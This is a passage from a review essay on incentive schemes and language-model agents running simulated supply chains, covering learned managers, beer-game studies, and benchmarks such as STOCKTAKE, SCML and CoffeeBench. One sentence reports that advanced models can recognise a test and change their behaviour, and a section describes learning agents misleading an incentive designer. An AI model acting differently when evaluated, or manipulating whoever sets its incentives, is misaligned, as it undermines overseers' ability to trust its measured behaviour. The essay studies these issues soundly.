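One missing comparison is with a good plan for the whole chain, though the published prices allow a rough estimate of what such a plan would earn. Buying a cheap part a week early costs 3, including 1 to store the finished item, while an expensive part costs 5. Building up stock may therefore be a cheaper way to deliver on time than switching suppliers. Suppose each factory keeps 150 items ready, enough for the busiest week. It can order only 99 parts a week from each supplier, so it needs some expensive parts after busy weeks. If it buys an average of 80 cheap parts and 20 expensive ones a week, its weekly profit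 would be 1,000 − 260 − 150 = 590. If the chain always earned the bonus, each factory's reward would be about 0.82.

The factories without a manager may also have planned poorly. A factory that always ordered 99 cheap parts a week would sell about 98 items a week and have roughly 40 in stock on average. Its profit would be 980 − 198 − 40 = 742, worth 0.57 even if the chain never earned a bonus. The trained factories earned 0.505 with their bonuses included.

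Both figures are estimates that could change with the details of the simulator. If they are roughly right, the manager closed only about a third of the gap between the independent learners and a simple coordinated plan. The 22.2% gain would then look large partly because the factories started from a low score.

To test whether the manager needs to learn at all, the researchers could pay the same small subsidy for every expensive part, every week, and see how much of the gain remains. In a small pollution simulation in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026), a simple subsidy was enough to make a learning agent choose a cleaner but more expensive route much more often. A fixed subsidy might work equally well for the factories, or it might waste money in weeks when they already have enough stock.

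Training every factory on the average reward, without payments, would show how much conflict the manager left in place. If the factories still scored only 0.617, the remaining losses would come from planning. If they scored much higher, the payments would have removed only part of the conflict.

Finally, Akatsuka and colleagues took their scores from the end of training, while the manager and the factories were still adapting to each other. They did not test the finished manager with new factories, so its rates may work only for the agents it trained with.

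*Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) makes most of these comparisons in a different setting, the Coin Game. Two players, one red and one blue, collect red and blue coins on a 7 × 7 grid. Each coin is worth 1 to the player of the same colour and 0.2 to the other player. Together they earn the most if each leaves the other's coins alone, but a selfish player takes every coin within reach. A learning agent called the principal recommends moves to both players and promises payments for following them.

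Ivanov and colleagues compared their method with selfish players and fully cooperative players. With the principal's payments, the players together earned about as much as fully cooperative ones, and the payments came to just over 30% of those earnings. To check the result, the researchers fixed the principal's policy and trained new players from scratch. The new players followed its recommendations in about 80% to 90% of situations and still earned nearly the maximum. A simpler scheme, which spent the same share of the earnings but divided it by a fixed rule, did much worse because it paid too much in some situations and too little in others. This is good evidence that learning when to pay can be worthwhile, at least in the Coin Game, but the factory study has no equivalent test.

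### Agents that learn to exploit the manager

Akatsuka and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that the factories are naive learners, which respond to the current rates and never try to influence future ones. Real firms might try to exploit the manager, or ignore it and keep their old policies.

If the manager raises its rate whenever a factory buys few expensive parts, a factory that would have bought them anyway could exploit this by refusing for a few weeks. It would lose some bonuses but earn more from then on. In *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (2026), the agent being paid can likewise give up some immediate reward to mislead the designer about what it wants. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (2026) considers an agent that already prefers the sustainable option. Even this agent may gain by imitating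 a less responsible one, if the better incentives it then receives are worth more than what it loses by acting against its preference.

Paying for orders could also be exploited. If the rate for a part exceeded its price plus the cost of storage, a factory could profit by ordering parts it didn't need. The low average payment suggests this did not happen in the experiment, but a factory that could push the rates up would have a reason to do so. Paying only for on-time deliveries would prevent this, though agents can learn to exploit almost any score.

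The VCG rule deals with such behaviour by making honest reporting each firm's best strategy. But it requires each firm to report all its costs and benefits, and as the retailer's example showed, someone has to cover the deficit. A learned manager doesn't need these reports, but firms may still be able to mislead it.

### Whether the designer counts the cost

Learned-incentive methods differ in how much the designer loses for each unit of incentive it pays out. This matters when comparing their results, because a designer that loses almost nothing by paying incentives can change nearly any behaviour.

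In an early example, Shu and Tian's *M3RL* (2018), a manager offers workers contracts, each consisting of a task and a bonus. When a worker completes its task, the manager earns the value of the task minus the full bonus. In one of their two games, each item collected is worth 3 to the manager and the bonus is 1 or 2. A worker who would rather collect something else, which it values at 1, needs a bonus of 2 to prefer the assigned task, and the manager keeps the remaining 1. Some workers accept tasks that they cannot do. Since the manager pays only for finished tasks, it loses time on these workers but pays them nothing.

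Charging the manager the full price made learning harder in the second game, where it earns nothing until workers have completed several preliminary tasks. Paying for those tasks long before seeing any return could make the manager too cautious to discover the profitable plan. Shu and Tian therefore ignored the payments during the first part of training but still subtracted them from the results they reported. Most of their workers followed fixed rules. With workers trained by reinforcement learning instead, the manager learned more slowly but eventually did about as well. These workers had already finished their own training, however, so they did not adapt to the manager's payments as the factories did.

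Akatsuka and colleagues also subtract payments in full, as do Zhang, Chen and colleagues, whose designer maximises its own benefit minus what it pays. Ivanov and colleagues' principal gives payments a tenth of the weight it gives the players' earnings, so that saving money does not get in the way of cooperation. If the players earn W from coins, payments of 0.3W bring their total to 1.3W, but the manager reward, as Akatsuka and colleagues define it, would be 0.7W. By that measure, the principal is worth what it pays only if selfish players would earn less than 70% of the maximum without it.

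Wei, Han and Fu (2026), in *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems*, also charge their designer a tenth of its payments. Two robots cross a grid towards a goal worth 10 to each, and the designer offers them money to go to other goals worth 8. The paper reports the designer's result with and without the cost of payments, so readers can easily work out the full cost. The algorithm reached different solutions depending on how the robots behaved at the start.

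| Robots' behaviour at the start | Payments promised | Designer's result before payments | Minus a tenth of payments | Minus all payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for themselves | 3.44 | 0.41 | 0.07 | −3.02 |
| Best for the designer | 7.59 | 9.70 | 8.94 | 2.10 |
| One robot likely to reach the designer's goals, the other unlikely | 3.74 | 2.12 | 1.75 | −1.62 |

All three solutions look profitable when the designer bears a tenth of the cost, but two of them lose money at the full price. The last column understates profits a little, because it counts every promised payment even if a robot fails to collect it, and because a designer facing the full price would have offered less. Still, the only solution that remains profitable began with robots that already behaved as the designer wanted. A designer starting with self-interested robots would care more about the first row.

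*Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates the planner's budget from its main goal, which is the best result for the group. The planner taxes some agents and subsidises others, aiming for taxes and subsidies that cancel out. The planner isn't given the agents' objectives, so it makes small random changes to the payments and learns from the responses. One measure is how far the group's cost is above the minimum, and the other is the planner's net gain or loss. In a simulation of three countries that pollute shared waters, both measures approached zero.

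Reporting the measures separately is clearer than giving a single combined score, because it shows whether the planner relied on outside money to succeed. It doesn't show how each country fares, since taxes and subsidies can balance overall even if one country pays most of the taxes. The method also assumes that the countries respond directly to the current payments and do not try to mislead the planner.

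### Which figure answers which question

The raw reward is the right measure of whether the chain as a whole does better, because payments between the manager and the factories do not directly affect it. In the factory study, it rose by 0.112. The raw reward combines profit and punctuality, so readers who weigh them differently would need separate results for each.

The average agent reward of 0.625 doesn't settle whether a factory would want to take part, because each factory would compare its own reward with what it could earn by staying out. If the other two stayed in and bought enough expensive parts, an outsider would still receive the bonus while buying only cheap parts. It might then earn more than 0.625, even though all three would be worse off if everyone left. To test this, the researchers could remove one factory from the scheme and let it learn again while the manager continued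 to pay the others.

The manager reward shows whether the scheme is worth running for whoever pays for it. The reported rise from 0.505 to 0.610 shows this only for a sponsor who values the factories' profit and punctuality exactly as the factories do. Any other sponsor would need to subtract the payments, including the larger ones early in training, from the benefits it receives, and compare the result with what it would have had without the manager.

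## Language-model agents that run a chain together

The factories that Akatsuka and colleagues rewarded for cooperating trained for 500 simulated years. A large language model can place orders from week 1 because it has already learned what stock, backlog and suppliers are from its training text.

*InvAgent* (Quan and Liu, 2024) describes an early system with a separate language-model agent for each of four firms. Every round, a program gives each agent its lead time, stock, backlog, recent sales and incoming deliveries, and the order that the next firm downstream has just placed. The agent replies with a sentence or two of reasoning, then its own order as a number in brackets. The program collects the four orders, moves the goods and starts the next round.

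Part of an agent's success can come from its prompt. Quan and Liu's prompt includes a "golden rule" that the goods on order should equal the expected incoming orders plus the backlog, along with advice to spread orders out to prevent the bullwhip effect. The rule makes the model count its supply line, which Sterman's players mostly failed to do, so a good score partly measures how well the model follows advice.

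Instructions can also make the swings worse. In *LLMs for Supply Chain Management*, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2025) told agents in a beer game to avoid risk, be neutral about it or accept it. Agents told to avoid risk ordered extra to prevent shortages and produced the largest swings, while neutral agents produced the smallest. The size of the bullwhip effect therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

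### Agents that negotiate their orders

Jannelli and colleagues tested whether agents do better when they can talk to their neighbours. They simulated three firms run by Gemini 1.5 models, with customers who bought between 0 and 20 units per period. Some agents worked alone, some shared information with a neighbour, and some negotiated. The researchers also gave some agents a tool that predicts the next incoming order from the last 30.

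In a negotiation, the two neighbours' forecasts set the ends of a range. The agents exchange offers for three rounds and then name a final amount. They usually settled on the average, and when they didn't, the supplier tended to give in to the customer.

With the smaller model, Gemini Flash, sharing information cut the chain's cost by 92.8% compared with agents working alone. Adding the forecasting tool cut the remaining cost by 67.9%, and negotiation cut what was left by 50.7%. Together, these reductions imply that the chain's cost with negotiating agents was about 1% of its cost with agents working alone.

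The fall was so large mainly because the lone agents ordered so badly. Among the Flash set-ups, only theirs cost more than a simple benchmark that ordered up to 100 units whenever stock fell below 60. A more impressive result is that, with both Gemini models, the negotiating agents beat firms that ordered exactly what the forecasting tool predicted. But since the agents mostly settled halfway between the two forecasts, a rule that averages them might have done as well, and Jannelli and colleagues did not include one.

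They also tested each set-up on a single demand path, with the models' randomness turned almost off. The results therefore can't show whether negotiation would help as much if demand followed a different path.

In a second set of experiments, the agents tried to keep their orders steady instead of minimising cost. Jannelli and colleagues measured the bullwhip effect by multiplying the three firms' coefficients of variation (the standard deviation of a firm's orders divided by their mean), and treated the effect as negligible if the product was below 1. This measure doesn't compare orders with customer demand. Suppose demand has a coefficient of 0.3, the firms' orders have coefficients of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and all the averages are equal. The product is only 0.32, but the variance of the top firm's orders is nine times that of demand. Negotiation gave the lowest values for both models, which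 is evidence of steadier orders but not of a negligible bullwhip effect.

### Language models against student teams

The May 2026 study by Long and colleagues is much more detailed. Four copies of a model play the beer game, with the classic jump in demand from 4 to 8 cases a week. The prompt gives each agent its costs, lead times and current situation, but no ordering rule. Long and colleagues ran each set-up 30 times and compared the costs with those of teams made up of more than 100 Georgia Tech students in total.

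The headline saving of 80% comes from a 20-week version of the game, in which the best agents averaged a cost of 652 and the student teams averaged 3,207. A few teams with very high costs raised the students' average. Compared with the median team's cost of 1,735, the agents' saving was still 62%. Even the best student team, at 696, had a slightly higher cost than the agents' average.

Whether GPT-5 mini did better than the students depends on which average one uses. Without any help, it ran up a cost of 2,142, a third less than the students' mean but more than seven of the eleven teams spent. Long and colleagues also dropped a twelfth team, which had a cost of 208,920. Including it would raise the students' mean to about 20,350 and the best agents' saving against that mean to 97%, but would raise the median only to 1,880.

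Beating the students is also a fairly weak test. In a similar game, Sterman's benchmark rule incurred a cost of 204 over about 36 weeks, although he chose its settings with hindsight. Long and colleagues compare their agents with students and with one another, but not with a fixed ordering rule, so it is hard to tell how much better the agents could have done.

### Model choice, budgets, data and wording

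Long and colleagues tried four ways to lower the agents' costs. They changed the model, capped each agent's spending, told every agent what customers were buying that week, and reworded the goal. The table shows the average cost of the 20-week game.

| Change | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 mini | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,093 | 2,142 | 2,080 | 728 |
| Budget cap | 4,351 | 1,608 | 1,235 | 708 |
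| Current demand shared | 4,383 | 1,765 | 1,559 | 678 |
| Budget cap and current demand | – | 1,596 | 1,063 | 652 |
| Goal reworded | 3,956 | 2,620 | 1,758 | 1,236 |

The choice of model mattered most. Moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini cut the cost by 70%, and the Qwen agents without help did better than any other model with help. Long and colleagues conclude that firms should choose models that reason well and follow instructions. But DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, broke the ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases.

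It is also unclear which Qwen model achieved the best result. In the text it is Qwen-3 4B, which can reason step by step before answering, but in the cost table it is Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, an older model not trained to do this. If the table is right, the agents with the lowest costs in the study were not reasoning models.

The budget cap helped the weaker models most because it stopped them from placing huge orders when they ran out of stock. In the 25-week version of the game, Long and colleagues set the cap at twice the total customer demand, which required knowing demand for the whole game before it began. As they acknowledge, a firm that guessed too low would stop its agent from responding to a real rise in demand.

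More data did not always help. Five weeks of demand history and an analysis of its volatility cut GPT-4o mini's cost by 69%, but the newer models did worse with this than with the current week's demand alone. Information about inventory and goods on order helped little and often made orders swing more. Croson and Donohue's students, by contrast, ordered more steadily when they could see every firm's stock.

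Rewording the goal had a surprisingly large effect on cost. When the prompt told agents to minimise a weighted average of backlog and holding costs instead of total cost, which is nearly the same goal, GPT-5 mini's cost rose by 22% and Qwen's by 70%, while Llama's fell by 15%. These figures come from Long and colleagues' own table and contradict their claim that the effect is negligible for advanced models. Anyone comparing two models with a single prompt could therefore be measuring which one the wording happens to suit.

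### The same game played thirty times

An average can hide occasional games with very high costs, so the next table shows how much the cost varied when each model played the 25-week game 30 times with the same prompt and customer demand.

| Model | Mean cost | Worst cost | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |

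Only six student teams in the comparison played for 25 weeks. Their median cost was 3,528, less than the mean for GPT-5 mini or Llama. Like the models' costs, the students' varied a great deal, from 1,583 to 14,755.

The coefficient of variation can also make a bad model look dependable. In the shorter game, GPT-4o mini had the lowest coefficient of any model, at 13%, and Llama 4 Maverick had the highest, at 46%. But both had a standard deviation of somewhat over 900. GPT-4o mini's coefficient was lower because its mean cost was more than three times as high.

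Long and colleagues call the growth of these differences "agent bullwhip". The usual bullwhip ratio measures how much a firm's orders vary from week to week within one game. Agent bullwhip instead concerns how much a firm's order in a given week varies from one run to the next:

σ²(*k*, *t*) = variance, across identical runs, of firm *k*'s order in week *t*.

Agent bullwhip occurs when the variance in orders across repeated runs grows from one firm to the next up the chain, or from one week to the next at the same firm. Suppose that in week 15 the retailer orders 7 cases in half the runs and 9 in the other half, while the factory orders 0 in half and 20 in the other half. The variance is 1 at the retailer and 100 at the factory. A firm that follows a fixed but bad rule can have a very large bullwhip ratio and no agent bullwhip, because it makes the same mistakes in every run.

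The retailer's orders were nearly the same in every Qwen run, while the distributor's and factory's varied widely. The differences between runs also grew as the game went on. If an agent orders a few more cases in one run than in another, its later stock and backlog will differ too, so the model gets a different prompt every week after that.

### Separating demand from the agents' decisions

In ordinary business, orders vary both because customers buy different amounts and because the agents respond inconsistently. Long and colleagues separate these causes with a standard identity, in which *q* is an order and *D* is the demand path:

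Var(*q*) = Var(E[*q* | *D*]) + E[Var(*q* | *D*)].

The first term is the variance of the average order across demand paths. The second is the variance between runs on the same path, averaged over the paths. Suppose an agent orders 6 or 10 cases when demand is low and 14 or 22 when it is high, with all four equally likely. The average orders are 8 and 18, and their variance is 25. The variances around those averages are 4 and 16, which average 10. The total variance is 35, and the agent's inconsistency accounts for 10 of it.

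All 30 runs used the same demand path, so the first term was zero and all the variation between runs came from the agents. To check whether the jump in demand had triggered this variation, Long and colleagues also ran games in which customers bought 4 cases every week. Orders still differed between runs, and the differences still increased up the chain and over time. These tests show that the agents can create instability by themselves, but not what share of the variation they would cause in a chain with changing demand.

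A simple model shows how small inconsistencies could grow this much. Suppose every firm follows an order-up-to policy, but its target contains a random error with variance σ². An error that raises this week's order lowers next week's by the same amount, as the firm corrects its inventory position. Each firm therefore adds 2σ² to the variance of its orders. It also amplifies the variation it receives from the firm below. Long and colleagues show that the decision-driven variance at firm *k* is at least

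2σ²(1 + Γ + Γ² + … + Γᵏ⁻¹), where Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ²/(2 − λ).

Here λ is how far the forecast moves towards the latest order, and θ is the number of weeks of forecast demand that the target covers. If λ = 0.2 and θ = 3, then Γ = 2.6. With σ² = 1 at every firm, the variance is at least 2 at the retailer, 7.2 at the wholesaler, 20.7 at the distributor and 55.9 at the factory. Errors of about one case in each firm's target produce differences of more than seven cases in the factory's orders. The formula assumes that firms can return goods and that their errors are independent. Long and colleagues do not claim that language models follow this rule.

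### Why voting did not help

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a common way to make their answers more consistent is to ask the same question several times and take the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and then 100 answers for every order. The orders still varied widely between runs, and taking the median answer instead worked no better.

Long and colleagues conclude that the model lacks a stable ordering policy and makes systematic errors, such as neglecting goods on order. But systematic errors alone would lead to the same bad orders in every run. For the vote to change between runs, the model must give different answers about equally often in some situations. If it answers 8 half the time and 16 the other half, even a vote of 100 answers is close to a coin toss. The chain can then amplify the difference between a run that starts with 8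 and one that starts with 16. The researchers could test this explanation by giving the model the same situation repeatedly, outside the game, and measuring the spread of its answers.

### Training one shared model or four separate ones

Long and colleagues then trained Qwen-3 4B on simulated beer games. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which needs no critic to predict future costs. Instead, it plays a group of games with the current model and compares the results. In the version that worked best, each order gets a score based on what the firm paid from that week to the end of the game:

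score = (average cost in the group − cost in this game) / standard deviation of costs in the group.

If the wholesaler's remaining costs after week 10 are 100, 120, 140 and 160 in four games, its week-10 orders get scores of about 1.3, 0.4, −0.4 and −1.3. Training makes the orders with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

All four firms used the same model, which learned from all their decisions. During training, demand varied at random around averages of 5 to 20 cases. The test used the classic jump in demand from 4 to 8 cases. In it, the mean cost fell 40%, from 1,585 to 952, the worst cost fell from 2,847 to 1,353, and the coefficient of variation fell from 26% to 13%. A budget cap without training also cut the coefficient to 12%, but lowered the mean cost by only 22%.

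The researchers also trained a separate model for each firm, using only that firm's own costs. The chain then cost more to run than with the untrained model. Long and colleagues take the contrast as evidence that agents need feedback about the costs of the whole system.

Their results do not support this reading. They describe the successful method as using system-level rewards, but the results they report come from agents rewarded based on their own firm's cost. They had also tried rewarding the shared model based on the whole chain's cost, which worked less well.

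| | Rewarded for own cost | Rewarded for the chain's cost |
|---|---|---|
| One shared model | Best result, mean cost 952 | Improvement smaller than with own cost |
| Four separate models | Worse than no training | No result reported |

The main comparison is therefore between shared and separate models, both rewarded for the firm's own cost. Sharing could help because a shared model learns from four times as many decisions, drawn from every position in the chain. Its partners also improve as it does, while four separate models must adapt to partners that may be learning different habits.

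Long and colleagues suggest that a shared model learns how one firm's orders affect the others because it combines the experience of all four. But when each firm's reward depends only on its own costs, training never penalises the retailer's orders for the costs they cause at the factory. The model may instead have learned to order more steadily, which helps in every position.

The missing experiment would train four separate models on the chain's total cost. If they did well, system-level feedback could make up for the lack of a shared model. If they did badly, the advantage would probably come from sharing a model. The answer matters to independent firms, which may be unwilling to reveal their costs but might all agree to use the same ordering model. Long and colleagues trained their model entirely on simulated demand and costs, so a group of firms could do the same without exchanging private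 data.

### What the models may remember

Long and colleagues name the Beer Distribution Game in their prompt and use its best-known demand pattern in their test. A model trained on descriptions of the game may have learned that demand rises to 8 in week 5 and then stays there. It could then avoid overreacting to the rise, while a student seeing the game for the first time would not know whether demand might rise again. In that case, the comparison with students would partly measure the model's recall of the game.

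Wang, Hong and colleagues mention the concern that models may also have seen the answers to other classic games, such as the prisoner's dilemma. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) adds that advanced models can sometimes recognise a test, work out its purpose and change their behaviour. According to *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), no earlier public system compared interacting agents with human data while also checking for training-data contamination.

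Remembering the game is not enough to play it well. GPT-4o mini was also given the game's name, and its costs were still more than twice those of the average student team. Memory might even make play worse, if a model imitates the panicked ordering that many accounts of the game describe. Recall also can't easily explain the gain from training, because the model had the same general knowledge before and after. But it could help explain why newer models did better than older ones, if the newer ones recall the game more accurately or recognise it more often.

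Joo and colleagues omit the game's name as a precaution. A stronger test would change the demand pattern so that remembering the usual one misleads the model. For example, demand could rise from 4 to 6 in week 9, or fall from 8 to 4. If a model prepares for demand of 8 cases before anyone orders them, its orders probably reflect memory of the game. If it beats a fixed ordering rule by the same margin under several unfamiliar patterns, memory is unlikely to explain its success.

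### Sharing with one neighbour, and mixing models

Real firms rarely show their stock to the whole supply chain, but they may trust one partner. In *LLM-based Agents in Supply Chain Games*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) let only two neighbouring firms share information and compared this with full sharing and no sharing. They ran 32 games of 20 periods for each set-up, using DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen 2.5-32B and Llama 3.1-8B.

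They report that any form of sharing made orders steadier, and that sharing between two firms worked about as well as sharing among all four. Statistical tests support the first finding. The second is less secure, because two kinds of sharing can both be better than none and still differ from each other. The study's only table of results compares the models, with DeepSeek the steadiest and Llama the least steady, and doesn't include a test of partial against full sharing.

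The researchers also gave the two sharing firms in an all-Llama chain stronger models. Orders then varied about as little as in a chain run entirely by Qwen, so a chain may become steadier without a strong model at every firm.

Upgrading a single firm can instead raise the chain's total cost. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang and colleagues gave one firm a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-5, and left older models at the other three. When the firms shared no information and the upgraded firm was the wholesaler, distributor or factory, its own cost fell but the total rose. Upgrading all four firms lowered the total, as the next table shows.

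| Model at all four firms | Chain's cost without sharing | Chain's cost with sharing |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 751 | 585 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 487 | 407 |
| GPT-4.1 | 642 | 586 |
| GPT-5 | 567 | 412 |

The single upgraded agent that Jiang and colleagues describe as self-interested may have just been following its prompt. In the runs without sharing, they instructed every agent to consider only its own situation.

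### Noticing a problem without ordering well

A language model can explain a supply problem correctly and still place a poor order. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) presents a test to measure this gap. Unlike the beer game, the test has a single agent, which orders stock for an electronics importer over 26 weeks.

Six problems can occur that the agent can't observe directly: demand may shift, a supplier may fail, freight prices may jump, a port may become congested, quality may fall or a canal may close. The agent sees only symptoms, such as longer waits at the port. Each week it must place an order and write down its reasons. Sea freight costs $4 a unit and takes three weeks, air freight costs $15 a unit and arrives the next week, and every missed sale costs $20.

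Deb and Krishnan compare the agent with two programs that face the same events. The simple one follows an order-up-to policy and ignores every symptom. The reference program uses the same weekly observations as the agent to calculate how likely each problem is, simulates about 200 possible futures and chooses the cheapest action. The agent's skill is

skill = (simple program's cost − agent's cost) / (simple program's cost − reference program's cost).

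This comparison is fairer than the one in *AIM-Bench* (2025), an earlier set of inventory tests, which uses the best orders calculated once actual demand is known. In July 2026, Deb and Krishnan ran four models once on each of 50 event sequences, generated at random so that no model could have read about them.

| Model | Problems it named | Average skill | Sequences on which it beat the simple program |
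|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 28 of 50 |

The models detected problems about equally well, usually in the week the problems began, but their costs were very different. Grok and DeepSeek did worse on average than a program that ignored the problems.

An agent can rely too much or too little on goods already in transit. In one sequence, Claude correctly recognised that the port was congested, but it stopped ordering by sea because it already had 104 units in transit. Those units were stuck behind the congestion, and Claude spent four weeks with no stock. In another, DeepSeek recognised a canal closure that lasted only two weeks. It ordered 80 more units, although it was selling about 20 a week and already had 117 on the way that could arrive soon.

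Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models' main weakness is in acting on what they know. Good evidence shows that naming a problem is not enough, but naming a problem is only a small part of understanding it. The reference program has the true probability that congestion will last another week, while the models receive only a general description. An agent may therefore order badly because it misjudges how long the congestion will last, rather than because it fails to act on a correct judgement. Giving the models the same probabilities would show how much of the gap between them and the reference program remains.

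Like Barati and Hu's benchmark, STOCKTAKE has a single decision-maker, so poor coordination cannot explain a low score. If a model orders erratically even when it decides alone, better communication between firms may not fix a supply chain that it runs.

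## Competing firms, profit scores and performance targets

Firms that trade with each other have to agree on a price as well as a quantity. The beer game leaves prices out, and researchers judge its players by cost. In other simulations, each firm negotiates its own deals and keeps its own profit. These simulations are closer to real trade but harder to score, because a firm can raise its profit either by reducing waste or at the expense of its suppliers and customers.

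### Supply-chain tournaments

In the supply-chain game of the Trading Agent Competition (TAC), entrants wrote programs to run competing computer makers, which bought components and bid for customers' orders. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald write in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2024) that the 2003 tournament was prone to bouts of ruinous price cutting, and that a later study of the entrants' buying strategies helped to explain them.

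The Supply Chain Management League (SCML), part of a yearly contest for negotiating programs, concentrates on the bargaining itself. Mohammed, Greenwald and colleagues (2026), in *Supply Chain Management League (OneShot)*, describe the simpler of its two tracks. Each day, the simulator gives every factory in the first layer a fixed contract to buy raw material, and every factory in the second layer a fixed contract to sell finished goods. The two layers then bargain over the part that one makes and the other needs. Each pair of factories bargains in private for about 20 rounds, and each factory bargains with several partners at once. Agreements are binding, and goods perish at the end of the day. A factory earns

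profit = sales revenue − cost of parts − production cost − disposal cost − penalty for undelivered goods.

Suppose a factory must deliver 10 finished units at 20 each, parts cost 12 each, and production costs 3 per unit. If it buys exactly 10 parts, it earns 200 − 120 − 30 = 50. If it buys only 8 and pays a penalty of 10 for each missing unit, it earns 160 − 96 − 24 − 20 = 20. If it buys 12 and pays 1 to dispose of each spare part, it earns 200 − 144 − 30 − 2 = 24. In OneShot, the buyer and seller can choose only between two neighbouring whole-number prices, so paying the higher price for 10 parts costs this factory 10, while buying two parts too few costs it 30 and buying two too many costs it 26.

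The other track, Standard, leaves more room for strategy. *Supply Chain Management League (Standard)* (Mohammed, Greenwald and colleagues, 2025) lets factories store parts, negotiate delivery dates and bargain over a wider range of prices. The chain can also have more layers, so a factory in the middle has to negotiate with suppliers and customers at the same time.

Cautious programs did well in both tracks in 2025. Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2026) report in *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* that, for the second year in a row, the winners relied on rules of thumb for this game rather than complex models of their opponents. The Standard winner, AS0, calculates what a product will cost to make and store, and does not sell for less. OneShot had three joint winners. CostAverseAgent puts avoiding losses ahead of seeking large profits, and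 AlmostEqualAgent tries to share the gains with its partners so that they agree quickly. Rchan is more elaborate and adjusts its demands to its estimate of the market.

From 2020 on, every finalist had been able to beat the previous year's winner, but in 2025 the OneShot winner from 2024 scored 1.0915, ahead of the new winners' 1.0896, 1.0895 and 1.0892. In Standard, only AS0 beat the 2024 winner, by 1.009 to 0.992. The rules had not changed and entrants could read the old winners' code, so they had a good opportunity to improve on it.

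Aydoğan and colleagues conclude that in volatile markets, robustness and cost control often beat complex opponent modelling. The narrow price range in OneShot may be part of the reason, since a program that predicts its opponents perfectly can save at most 1 per part. This explanation works less well for Standard, where prices vary more.

### How the other entrants affect a score

Each entrant's score is its average profit after the organisers drop its best and worst simulations. Entrants earn that profit against what Mohammed and colleagues call an "unknown mix" of other programs, so a different mix could produce a different winner even if no program changed.

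For example, suppose two factories sell to the same customers. Each runs either a cautious program, which keeps the factory's price high, or one that undercuts its rival. The table shows what a factory earns in each case.

| Its own program | Rival is cautious | Rival undercuts |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10 | 4 |
| Undercutting | 12 | 2 |

If 80% of rivals are cautious, the undercutting program earns 10 on average and the cautious program earns 8.8. If only 20% are cautious, the undercutting program earns 4 and the cautious program earns 5.2. A tournament can therefore identify the better program against a particular mix of rivals, but neither of these programs is better against every mix.

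Wellman and colleagues survey empirical game-theoretic analysis, a method for dealing with this. Researchers simulate many combinations of programs, fill in a table like the one above with the average profits, and look for a mix in which no firm would gain by switching. In this example, half the firms in that mix are cautious, and every firm earns 7. If all the firms were cautious, each would earn 10, but any one of them could then gain 2 by undercutting. The method covers only the programs in the table, so adding a new program could change the result.

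SCML's practice tournaments show that a score is hard to interpret without knowing which other programs competed. In a run that SCML (2025) held the day after the final submission deadline, Rchan came first and CostAverseAgent fifth, but CostAverseAgent finished slightly ahead of it in the final. On the leaderboard of SCML's *Supply Chain Management League* (2026), from an undated practice run with new entrants, Rchan was third of 21 and AS0 only tenth of 22. AS0 may not have become any worse at running a factory. The gaps between programs are also small compared with the effect of luck. In the 2026 Standard run, the top program led by 245 points, according to ANAC, but its score had a standard deviation of 4,933 across 420 appearances.

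### One model among five fixed competitors

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, released in June 2026 and revised that November) gives every model it tests the same competitors. It simulates two coffee farmers, two roasters and two retailers for 90 days. The model under test runs one roaster, Roaster A. Claude Sonnet 5.5 runs the other five firms, with less reasoning effort than the tested models get.

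Each firm starts with $7,000 and tries to maximise its own net income. The agents post goods for sale, make offers, write private messages and pay invoices, with up to 20 actions a day. Green coffee keeps for 60 days and roasted coffee for 21. One farm ships reliably, while the other produces more cheaply but often delivers late or sends less than was ordered. The roasters must discover this for themselves. Demand quadruples during a two-week festival, and bad weather cuts the farms' output for a week.

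A full run costs $124 in model fees on average, and Sugiura and colleagues ran each model three times. The next table shows average net income in thousands of dollars. The ± values are standard deviations across the three runs.

| Who runs Roaster A | Roaster A | Both farms | Rival roaster | Both retailers | All six firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 15.9 ± 3.5 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 22.8 | 44.0 |
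| GPT-6 Astra | 14.4 ± 0.8 | 10.5 | 3.5 | 26.0 | 54.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5.6 ± 1.4 | 10.4 | −0.4 | 35.8 | 51.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.0 ± 0.9 | 5.3 | 0.4 | 27.9 | 38.6 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3.6 ± 0.6 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 22.5 | 35.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 2.6 ± 0.9 | 9.7 | 0.9 | 20.1 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.5 ± 0.02 | 12.7 | 0.2 | 27.7 | 43.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −0.2 ± 1.0 | 8.8 | −1.0 | 21.9 | 29.5 |
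| Rule-based program | 3.2 ± 3.5 | 4.5 | 10.3 | 16.8 | 34.8 |
| Program that does nothing | −2.8 ± 0 | 0.7 | 15.7 | 0.9 | 14.6 |

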